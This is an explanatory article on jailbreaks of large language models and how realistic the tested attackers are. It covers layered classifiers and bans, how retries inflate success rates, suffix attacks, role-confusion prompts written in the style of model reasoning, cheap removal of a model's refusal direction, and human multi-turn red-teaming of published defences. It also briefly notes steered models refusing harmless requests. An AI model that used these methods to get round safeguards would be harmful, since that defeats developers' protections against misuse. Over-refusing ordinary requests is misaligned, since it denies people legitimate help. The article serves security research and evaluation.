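# Jailbreak methods and whether they test realistic adversaries against large language models

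## What a jailbreak is and how an attacker is described

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model that bypasses its safeguards, so that it does something its developer tried to prevent. Large language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text in reply to text. They learn from enormous collections of writing, some of which would help a person write malware, run a fraud or make a weapon. Developers therefore train their models to decline certain requests and put further controls around them. The word "jailbreak" comes from mobile phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions.

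Criminals can use jailbreaks, but researchers and model developers also write them to test how well safeguards hold. Whoever designs such a test has to decide how much time the attacker has, how many accounts they can use, and whether they have a copy of the model on their own computer or only a chat window. Security researchers call a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, skill and budget a threat model. A safeguard can hold under one threat model and fail under another, so a test result means little without its threat model.

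### One request through a deployed service

Suppose a user with no laboratory training asks a commercial chatbot how to produce a chemical weapon. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the layers of safeguards against such requests around Claude, the company's model.

A request first goes through a safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests or replies and blocks the harmful ones. If the classifier lets the request through, the next defence is trained refusal in the language model itself. During training, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that get better ratings, such as refusing to explain how to make a chemical weapon. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden topics, so a harmful request that looks unlike those in training may not trigger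 a refusal. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), training is the first line of defence against misuse but does not yet prevent all of it, and separate classifiers on requests and replies have become standard for the most capable models.

If the model complies, a classifier also checks the answer as it comes out and can stop it. What happens next varies by product. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, a classifier hit visibly switches the user to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

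Other layers work more slowly. Anthropic runs further classifiers over past conversations to find jailbreaks already in use, and these can be more powerful than the live ones because no user is waiting for a reply. The company says it can often adjust its live classifiers to close a gap within one to ten days, while a deeper flaw may take weeks or months. It can also warn the user, or suspend or ban the account to stop further attempts from it. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026; it had given a figure of 1.45 million for the previous six months. These totals cover all policy violations, including use from unsupported regions, so they do not show how many users were banned for jailbreaking. Anthropic also vets some organisations by hand and lets them use models without the live classifiers when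 their work requires this.

A jailbreak defeats the layers of protection that act within the exchange itself. On an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, trained refusal is usually the only such layer, because the person running the model decides whether to add a classifier. On a service with input and output classifiers, a single prompt must look harmless to the input classifier, keep its meaning for the model, and draw out an answer that the output classifier lets through. The attacker still faces monitoring and bans, which many published jailbreak experiments leave out. Attackers get round these by other means, such as opening a new account.

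*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a stack of seven defences and found that they do not fail independently. Some harmful behaviours are easier to extract than others, whichever defence is in the way, and this difference accounted for 71% or 83% of the association between pairs of defences, depending on the statistical model. The failure rate of a stack therefore cannot be calculated by multiplying the failure rates of its layers. Three filters that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently, but the real figure can only be measured by attacking the assembled system.

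Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one unblocks little beyond one specific behaviour. Anthropic's report concentrates on universal jailbreaks because the company assumes that a novice building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would have to get past the safeguards for each. The company concedes that its protection is weaker where a little help is enough.

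### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. News coverage often confuses jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read for somebody else. For example, a web page might contain text telling an AI assistant to forward its user's emails, and the victim is the user who asked for a summary of the page. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 security studies, makes the same distinction: jailbreak research assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, while prompt injection research assumes a malicious third party and a benign user.

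Jailbreaks and prompt injections exploit the same weakness. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Zhou and colleagues point out that nothing in current models enforces the difference in rank between these sources. The defences still differ because banning the user is a possible response to a jailbreak but would achieve nothing against a prompt injection, where the user is the victim.

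### Attack success rate and the effect of retries

Most jailbreak papers report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, judged to have succeeded. The two versions can differ widely. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 50 harmful requests and exactly one attempt per request works, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates generally count requests, although the name suggests they count attacks.

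Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% against a small open-weight model and a rival scored 31%. The higher-scoring method had drawn 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising one, while the rival had drawn only one. They then gave harmful requests without any jailbreak to a model from the same family, drawing 50 replies to each with the randomness of its output turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Another team, using a somewhat different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model. Much of the success that such comparisons seem to credit to clever technique may come from drawing many replies.

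The arithmetic is short. Let $p$ be the chance that one try succeeds. The chance that it fails is $1-p$, and if tries are independent, the chance that $k$ of them all fail is $(1-p)^k$. At least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.5\%$, a safeguard that stops 199 tries out of 200, the chance of at least one success is about 39% after 100 tries, 50% after roughly 140, and 99% after 1,000. A safeguard that does very well in a single-try test can therefore offer almost no protection against an attacker who runs a script for an afternoon without being interrupted.

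Real tries are not independent, however, and $p$ varies between requests. An average of 0.5% could mean that every request has a 0.5% chance per try, or that one request in ten has a 5% chance and the rest have none. In the second case, 100 tries at each request succeed on about 10% of requests, and 1,000 tries do not raise that share. Any variation in $p$ makes the share of successful requests lower than the formula gives for the average, because each extra point of $p$ adds less to the chance of success than the one before.

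Figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show how large the gap can be; they concern prompt injection, but the arithmetic is the same. VentureBeat reported from the model's system card, the developer's published test results, that an attack on a version operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt, without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 85% by the tenth attempt and be nearly 100% long before the 200th. The measured rate at 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Presumably the attack succeeded almost at once in some test scenarios and hardly ever in others. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that when attacks repeatedly sample altered versions of one request, success rises slowly with the number of tries, at a rate that depends on how much requests vary in difficulty.

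An adaptive attacker, one who changes method in response to the defence and to earlier failures, becomes more likely to succeed with each try because later tries build on earlier ones. The provider counters this by repairing classifiers and banning accounts. The formula is therefore best read as a warning about single-try results, not as a forecast of what a particular attacker will achieve.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the replies by several methods. Attacks that translate the request into a language with little training text succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success. When another language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing, the figure was 2.7%. On one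 of the models, 31 of 50 final replies had just translated the request back into English. Retries can inflate the success rate further, because each additional reply is another chance for a lenient judge to err. Nguyen and colleagues also took requests that a model had refused when asked once and sent each one 100 times, unchanged. The success rate rose from zero to 100% by the phrase check, 50% by the stricter judge, and about 42% by a rough reading by hand.

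### Seven features of an attacker

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) note in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that threat models in machine learning traditionally describe the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Jailbreaks need a finer division, into seven features, because the capabilities that distinguish a crime from a laboratory test are mostly the attacker's time, money and collaborators.

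| Feature | What it records |
|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants from the model, and how complete and correct it has to be |
| Access | What the attacker can see and change: the parameters, the raw interface, or only a chat window |
| Skill | Knowledge of language models, and knowledge of the harmful subject itself |
| Query budget | How many requests the attacker can send before giving up or before the provider steps in |
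| Persistence | How long the attacker keeps going, and whether failures lead to a change of method |
| Tools | Software around the model, from a script that sends requests to an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps |
| Other accounts or models | Whether the attacker can spread the work over several accounts, or get parts of it from another model |

The attacker's goal sets the requirements for the other six attributes. Someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot needs one bad reply, while someone who wants a working weapon needs many correct ones and must be able to recognise them. The model helps the second attacker only by what it adds to other available tools, which researchers call uplift. A novice also has no equivalent of the judge that picks the best of 392 replies in a benchmark.

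Attackers are described as white-box or black-box according to their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of an input would raise or lower the chance of a wanted output. Following gradients step by step is an efficient way to search for inputs that break a model. A black-box attacker, such as a customer of a commercial chatbot, can only send inputs and see what comes back. Such an attacker can still develop an attack on an open-weight model and try it on the closed one. This is called a transfer attack, and it is one reason the table has a row for other models.

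Skill, query budget and persistence need separate rows because an attacker with more of one may need less of another. Apruzzese and colleagues illustrate this with a 2021 contest in which entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams fully succeeded. The winners, two scientists at the security firm Kaspersky, used 320 queries, the third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608, and the fourth-placed team used 9,982, most likely through automation. Research papers usually measure an attacker's effort by query count, and by that measure the winning attack took the least effort. But the winners submitted their last entry on day 42, while the lone entrant had finished by day 12. The 42 days overstate the labour somewhat, since the winners deliberately waited to see how their rivals did. Even so, query count can be a poor measure of expert labour, because an attack that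 uses few queries can take weeks of work and an automated one can use thousands with little human effort.

### The dispute before language models

Researchers studying image classifiers argued about unrealistic attackers well before chatbots. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Many papers on defences followed, often citing security as their motivation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined the rules that well over fifty of those papers shared. Under these rules, the attacker receives a randomly drawn image, may alter its pixels by no more than a small fixed amount, and wins if the classifier mislabels it.

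Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product whose attackers would be limited to making invisible changes to an existing image. Spammers compose their images from scratch. People who stream pirated boxing matches visibly crop or re-film the picture, because their viewers do not mind. The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues contrasted it with a photograph of a stop sign that had fallen over. Knocking a sign down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A car that can cope with missing signs has less need for a classifier hardened against invisible changes, particularly if the hardening makes it worse at reading ordinary signs.

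The usual reply is that security work should assume the worst case, since nobody can rule out a stronger attacker next year. This has some merit, because a classifier that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to withstand large ones, and a fixed limit on the changes lets researchers compare defences on equal terms. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that there could be good scientific reasons for studying the standard rules, but they objected to calling the results security.

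Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked at companies such as Meta and Norton, describe how Facebook defends against spam in practice. Its system has four layers, which check in turn for automation, illegitimate access, abnormal activity and forbidden content. The image and text classifiers that academics often attack are mostly in the last layer. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer caught them, and the first layer exists partly to stop the rapid automated querying on which many black-box attacks rely.

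They also went through the records of a commercial phishing detector for July 2022. It had marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain, and two of the researchers inspected about half of these until they had 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The tricks were crude, such as blurred logos and altered company names, and phishers had used some of them for decades. The researchers found no sign that the phishers had used gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot be certain, because a finished page seldom reveals how it was made, and they ended their conference slides of February 2023 by conceding that they could not yet prove the point. Their sample also contained only pages the detector had marked as uncertain, so it would have missed any attack good enough to get a page confidently classified as harmless. The study is therefore good evidence that simple methods work and that real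 attackers use them, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses complex ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions, which outsiders can neither inspect nor query at will.

Researchers studying language models now almost always let the attacker write any prompt, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, so Gilmer's complaint about artificial limits on the input no longer applies. Rando and colleagues argue that this freedom makes attacks harder to define and evaluate. Everyone could agree on what counted as an attack on pixels and when it had worked, but with free text both are matters of judgement. At the time, people writing prompts by hand were still better than automated search at finding the worst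 inputs, which is consistent with the view that attackers guess. The complaint about cost and setting still applies. Only 20% of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed included experiments on real systems, and in the studies of language model services that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they tested attacks. Rando and colleagues ask that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and that readers judge it by that aim.

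## The 2023 suffix attack and what it showed about trained refusal

For months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people wrote jailbreaks by hand and swapped them online. Many asked the model to play a character with no rules. Handwritten jailbreaks took ingenuity and often stopped working once developers trained against them. Researchers had long known how to generate misleading images automatically, but the same approach had mostly failed on chatbots, because a program can change a pixel slightly and check whether that helps, but it can only replace a word outright.

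In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made automatic search work on text. They searched for mostly meaningless text that, when added after a harmful request as a suffix, maximised the probability that the model would begin its reply by agreeing.

The search needs gradients, so the researchers ran it on open-weight models. In one experiment, they fitted a single suffix for each model to 25 harmful requests, then added it to 100 new ones. Vicuna-7B, a small model with weak safeguards, complied with 98% of the new requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, complied with 84%, while the best earlier search method reached 35% on that model.

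Zou and colleagues then took suffixes found on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another family of open models, and used them in a transfer attack on commercial chatbots. They had three suffixes and a longer one that joined them together, and they counted a request as broken if any of the four worked. These are the results over 388 requests:

| Model | Request alone | Best of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 86.6% |
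| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 66.0% |

Part of the attack's success comes from retries. No single suffix had a success rate above 34.5% against GPT-4, and an attack on PaLM 2 counted as successful if any of eight answers to the prompt was harmful. Even so, suffixes optimized on small public models also got much larger private models to comply with harmful requests.

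Zou and colleagues doubted that the low figure for Claude 2 meant newer models were already becoming safer. Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies, and work on images had shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and an imitation of it. They suggested building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the attack would succeed more often. They also suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface had stopped some requests before the model received them.

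Later work found transfer to be much less dependable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried suffixes on 13 open models and got inconsistent results. Models whose safety training only taught them to imitate example answers were easy to break, but those trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to break, even when the search for a suffix ran directly on them.

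### Two ways safety training can fail

In *Jailbroken*, released the same month as the suffix paper, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed a general two-part explanation of why jailbreaks work.

They call the first one "competing objectives". A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, the prompt may tell the model how to begin its reply, and the model complies because that instruction is harmless in itself. After that opening, a refusal would be an improbable continuation, so the model goes on to answer.

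The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous variety of text, but its safety training covers a much smaller range. It can therefore understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse, such as unusual encodings.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks. They tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and labelled the replies by hand. Simple methods worked on a minority of requests. Combinations did far better, and the best worked on 94% of requests for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model. They then tried 317 further requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks, and at least one of the three best methods worked on 96% of these for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

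They also tested their explanations for why the attacks worked. Telling GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable opening succeeded on 22% of requests, but on 6% when they replaced that opening with a neutral greeting. Telling it not to use the usual wording of refusals succeeded on 25%, and on none when they reversed the rules.

Two of their comparisons suggest that better models do not necessarily solve the problem. Claude v1.3 refused every request wrapped in a role-play, including a harmless one added as a control. Anthropic had apparently trained it to resist role-play, and that training worked, but other methods still jailbroke it. New abilities can also create new vulnerabilities if safety training does not keep up. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand encoded requests, while the more capable GPT-4 understood them and gave a harmful answer to 34%.

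The suffix attack fits both parts of the explanation. The suffix is designed to make the model begin its reply agreeably, and it is garbled text that safety training is unlikely to have covered. But Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the explanation a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation, from tests that combined techniques a model could resist individually.

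### Refusal in the opening words

Why should the first words of a reply matter so much? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. A model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of everything after it:

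$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\times P(h_2,\dots,h_n \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. The probability of the rest, given that token, may stay high. If it does, anything that gets the model past the first token will also get the rest of the answer.

To check for this shortcut in real models, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, an open model family from Google, with versions that had no safety training. They gave both versions of each model the same harmful replies and measured how much their predictions for each next token differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

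The researchers also took models with no safety training and started their replies with a standard refusal phrase. Without the phrase, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests and Gemma to 85.4%. With it, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The phrase made these models look almost as safe as safety-trained ones, because text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to help.

The way developers train models encourages the shortcut. People who write example answers do not start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse halfway through. Models that learn from ratings of their own replies soon refuse from the first word, so they rarely produce a harmful opening that they could learn to recover from.

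Qi and colleagues then tried to correct this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful reply breaks off and turns into a refusal. They also included ordinary requests so that the model would stay useful. When given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the original model continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases, compared with 2.8% after the further training. The suffix attack's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on the request list from the 2023 paper, and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another list. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped by about two points.

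The experiment supports the explanation, since deeper training weakened several attacks at once. But the suffix attack still worked on nearly one request in five, far more often than an attack that only supplied the opening, so a suffix probably does more than produce an agreeable first sentence.

Newer training methods can suppress harmful text later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method of training on pairs of better and worse answers with a version that introduces the material in stages. The staged version suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly over the whole reply, and its advantage was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens. The weakness that Qi and colleagues found thus results from how developers train models, and different training can reduce it.

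Models can evidently detect that a text is harmful and still go on writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activity partway through harmful replies by inserting the tokens that normally open a model's turn. The activity at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly the longer the reply had run.

### A direction for refusal inside the model

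In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in models' internal activity. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless requests through 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the average point for each kind of request and took the direction from one average to the other.

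This one direction controlled refusal. When the researchers erased it from a model's activity, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests, while its scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests too. One model, asked about the benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide that information because yoga might be dangerous.

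They also used the direction to examine a suffix attack on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the 13 models. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with a working suffix, and with random text of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly active for the plain requests and for those with random text, but the working suffix reduced its activity almost to the level seen with harmless requests. The parts of the model that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw on the harmful request, but they drew mainly on the suffix when the working suffix was added.

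This is the most direct evidence of how a suffix works, though it comes from one small model and one suffix. Arditi and colleagues add that they do not know what their direction represents. It might be refusal, harm or danger.

Later research suggests that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, attributes this finding to Zhao and colleagues (2025). A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This could explain an apparent contradiction that Arditi and colleagues mention. Their suffix almost completely suppressed the refusal direction, but an earlier study had found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

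Describing refusal as "a single direction" was also too simple. *Minionese* reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still used the original method, applying it to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

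### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

Developers have kept training their models against known jailbreaks, with some success. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studied six OpenAI models from 2025, including the GPT-5 family. OpenAI reported that standard jailbreaks worked on these models at most 4% of the time. Ye and colleagues then tried their own attack, adding text to the user's message that imitated the style of a model's private reasoning. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of the models and between 17% and 52% of the time on the GPT-5 family.

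Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they learn to act on its conclusions. Invisible tags mark which text is reasoning, which comes from the user and which comes from a tool such as a web browser. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify the source of a text largely by its style, even when the tags contradict it. They call this role confusion.

They tested the idea by rewriting the attack text to make the same argument without the typical phrasing of model reasoning. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument made almost no difference, as absurd justifications for complying worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

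In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues placed identical passages of web text inside each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening, where it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags and 85% with tags that marked the whole conversation as the user's. The tags therefore had almost no influence when the text was written in the style of reasoning.

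The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Among 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% when the model's activity least resembled its response to real reasoning to 90% when the resemblance was strongest. This is strong evidence of a link, especially together with the rewriting experiment. But Ye and colleagues could examine the internal activity of only four open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they could observe the attack's effect on GPT-5 but not its cause. They also did not examine the 2023 suffixes, and it is unknown whether role confusion plays any part in those.

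The finding suggests a limit to training against known attacks. A model can learn to distrust text that resembles reasoning, but if it cannot tell where that text came from, it must also distrust its own reasoning, which then becomes less useful. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, wondered in June whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the kind of attack Zou and colleagues introduced. He pointed to the company's dedicated classifiers as the relevant work.

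### How the suffix attacker compares with a real one

The 2023 attack used gradients, so the attacker needed a copy of a model, and anyone with a copy has easier ways to get harmful answers from it than searching for a suffix. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing the refusal direction from a model with 70 billion parameters costs less than $5 in computing. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six small updates. So although the suffix results on open models show a good deal about trained refusal, they are very little help in predicting what criminals would do.

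The transfer part of the work describes an outsider attacking a commercial service with suffixes found on an open model. This attacker is fairly realistic and even restrained, needing only a few messages per request because the compute-intensive search runs on their own computer, where the provider cannot observe it. However, the attack depends on having a suitable open model, and providers can easily recognise the strange-looking suffixes. Zou and colleagues showed their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected the published examples to stop working.

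The attacker in Zou and colleagues' study also sends a single message and gives up if it fails, whereas a person would reply or rephrase the request. In a small test of rephrasing, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed against GPT-3.5, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. Wei and colleagues let their attacker choose among methods, which is closer to real behaviour, but they too left longer conversations for later work.

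Zou and colleagues took their requests from a fixed list of 500 harmful instructions that they had compiled themselves. Such a list lets researchers compare attacks, but a real attacker has one project, can replace a question that the model refuses with another, and needs correct answers. The 2023 experiments counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, whether or not the answer would have been useful.

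Test rules can make attackers weaker or stronger than real ones. A standard benchmark that Arditi and colleagues used requires each model to run with its default system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Under that rule, the smallest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests after they removed its refusal direction. Without the system prompt, which someone running the model at home would leave out, the figure was 79.9%.

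### An attacker limited to likely text

Some researchers dismissed the suffixes as impractical because they were so strange. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) turned this objection into a testable rule in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Under their threat model, a jailbreak counts only if its wording is reasonably likely to occur in ordinary text.

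They measured likelihood by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens from books, websites, scientific papers, Reddit and computer code. The counts give the probability $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ that one token follows another. For a stretch of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, the perplexity is

$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

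Perplexity here is the average of how surprising the token pairs are, so common phrases score low. Boreiko and colleagues slid an eight-token window along each prompt and rejected the prompt if the perplexity in any window exceeded a limit, which they set so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. The attacker could send one message and could not alter the system prompt or start the model's reply. The attacker could also use the model's parameters, although only the 2023 suffix search needed them among the five attacks tested. They ran each attack on 300 harmful requests against ten open models and recorded how much computing it took.

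The filter stopped nearly all prompts from the original suffix search and from a later method that alters a suffix by random trial. Boreiko and colleagues then rebuilt both attacks so that they searched only text the filter would accept. The average success rate fell from 28% to 24% for the suffix search and from 89% to 82% for the random method, so neither attack depended on the odd wording that had made it easy to filter. Three attacks designed from the start to produce fluent text did worse, with average success rates between 10% and 19% under the same limit.

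Llama-3.1-8B resisted the 2023 suffix search better than the older, small Llama 2 chat model did, but it was no safer against the later random method. Without the limit, the suffix search succeeded on 36% of requests against the Llama 2 model and 10% against Llama-3.1-8B. The random method succeeded on 82% and 97%. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for their universal suffix on the same Llama 2 model, but with different requests, a different system prompt and a different method of judging replies.

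Gemma-7B resisted the random method best, at 46%. It often began to agree, as the attack intended, but then immediately refused, at least when its system prompt stressed safety. Qi and colleagues wanted training to produce this kind of recovery.

A stricter limit would block more attacks. When the filter let through only 95% of ordinary text, the random method had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on the small Llama 2 model. But a stricter limit would also block more legitimate users, some of whom would be blocked even under the looser limit. The looser limit rejected 0.3% of the benchmark's requests in English, 29% of the same requests in German and 68.7% in Finnish, because the filter was based on mostly English text.

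The rule against unusual text resembles the older limit on changes to images, and Boreiko and colleagues note that such limits helped research on image classifiers progress. Gilmer and colleagues had objected that no real attacker had to obey the image limit. That objection is weaker here, because a provider can enforce a limit on unusual text by installing a filter, and NVIDIA recommends one for commercial use.

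Still, "likely to occur" describes a prompt's wording rather than its sender. Real attackers care about natural wording only if a filter forces them to. The threat model leaves out whether attackers can continue the conversation, open new accounts or get help from another model, and whether the provider will notice and ban them. It also counts token pairs without regard to meaning. The text that Ye and colleagues used against GPT-5 consists of fluent English sentences, so a filter of this kind would probably let it through.

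## Twelve published defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves by running known attacks against the defended model and counting how many still work. Many have reported attack success rates close to zero. These tests simulate an attacker who reuses old prompts, sends each one once and learns nothing from a refusal. From 2024 onwards, several teams tested published defences and commercial models against adaptive attackers, both human and automated. These attackers succeeded far more often than the original tests had suggested.

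### Half an hour with a human tester

An early comparison came from Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers a chat window and 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Much like customers of a commercial chatbot, the testers could not access the model's parameters or write the start of its reply. Up to three testers tried each request independently, for at most 30 minutes each. A result counted as harmful only if a human reviewer and a language model both judged it to be.

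All four defences are built on the same small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RR and Cygnet disrupt the model's internal activity when it moves towards harmful content. LAT trains the model to refuse even while researchers disturb that activity. DERTA trains it to refuse partway through a reply, which Qi and colleagues also tried. Li and colleagues compared the testers with six automated attacks, and counted the automated attacks as successful on a request if any of the six worked.

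| Defence | Six automated attacks together | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 70.4% |

The paper's abstract reports more than 70% success against defences with single-digit rates under automated attack. This is true of LAT, where no single automated attack succeeded more than 5.8% of the time, and of Cygnet. It is not true of RR, where the testers succeeded on only about half the requests, or of DERTA, which automated attacks had already broken. Cygnet's 0% rate under automated attack comes from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt.

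The ranking changed as well as the rates. Cygnet did better than RR against automated attacks, but people broke it more often. A developer choosing between them on the automated results would have picked Cygnet.

The testers' successful attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and the 537 conversations that Scale AI published contain about five prompts each. Nearly 92% of successful attempts on the HarmBench requests took more than one turn, whereas the automated attacks had only one. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the testers' success came from human ingenuity and how much from being able to reply. Li and colleagues warn against reading it as a contest between people and programs. They also point out that a real attacker usually has a few requests rather than 240, and can spend longer than half an hour on each.

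Knowledge of the subject evidently mattered too, since skill at jailbreaking did not fully replace it. In a second experiment, the testers tried to recover hazardous biology from a model that researchers had trained to forget it. None had technical experience in biosecurity, and they made so little progress in 30 minutes that Li and colleagues removed the time limit and let them work for 240 hours in total on 43 questions. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their own rate against any of the four defences above.

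Some of the defences also made the model worse for legitimate users, and a low attack success rate is easier to achieve when a defence does this. Testers reported that RR began producing gibberish when certain words came up, even in harmless conversations, and one wrote that they would avoid all of these models as a user.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences for AI agents more than half the time by adapting their attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several other institutions. They picked an attack to suit each of twelve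 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations.

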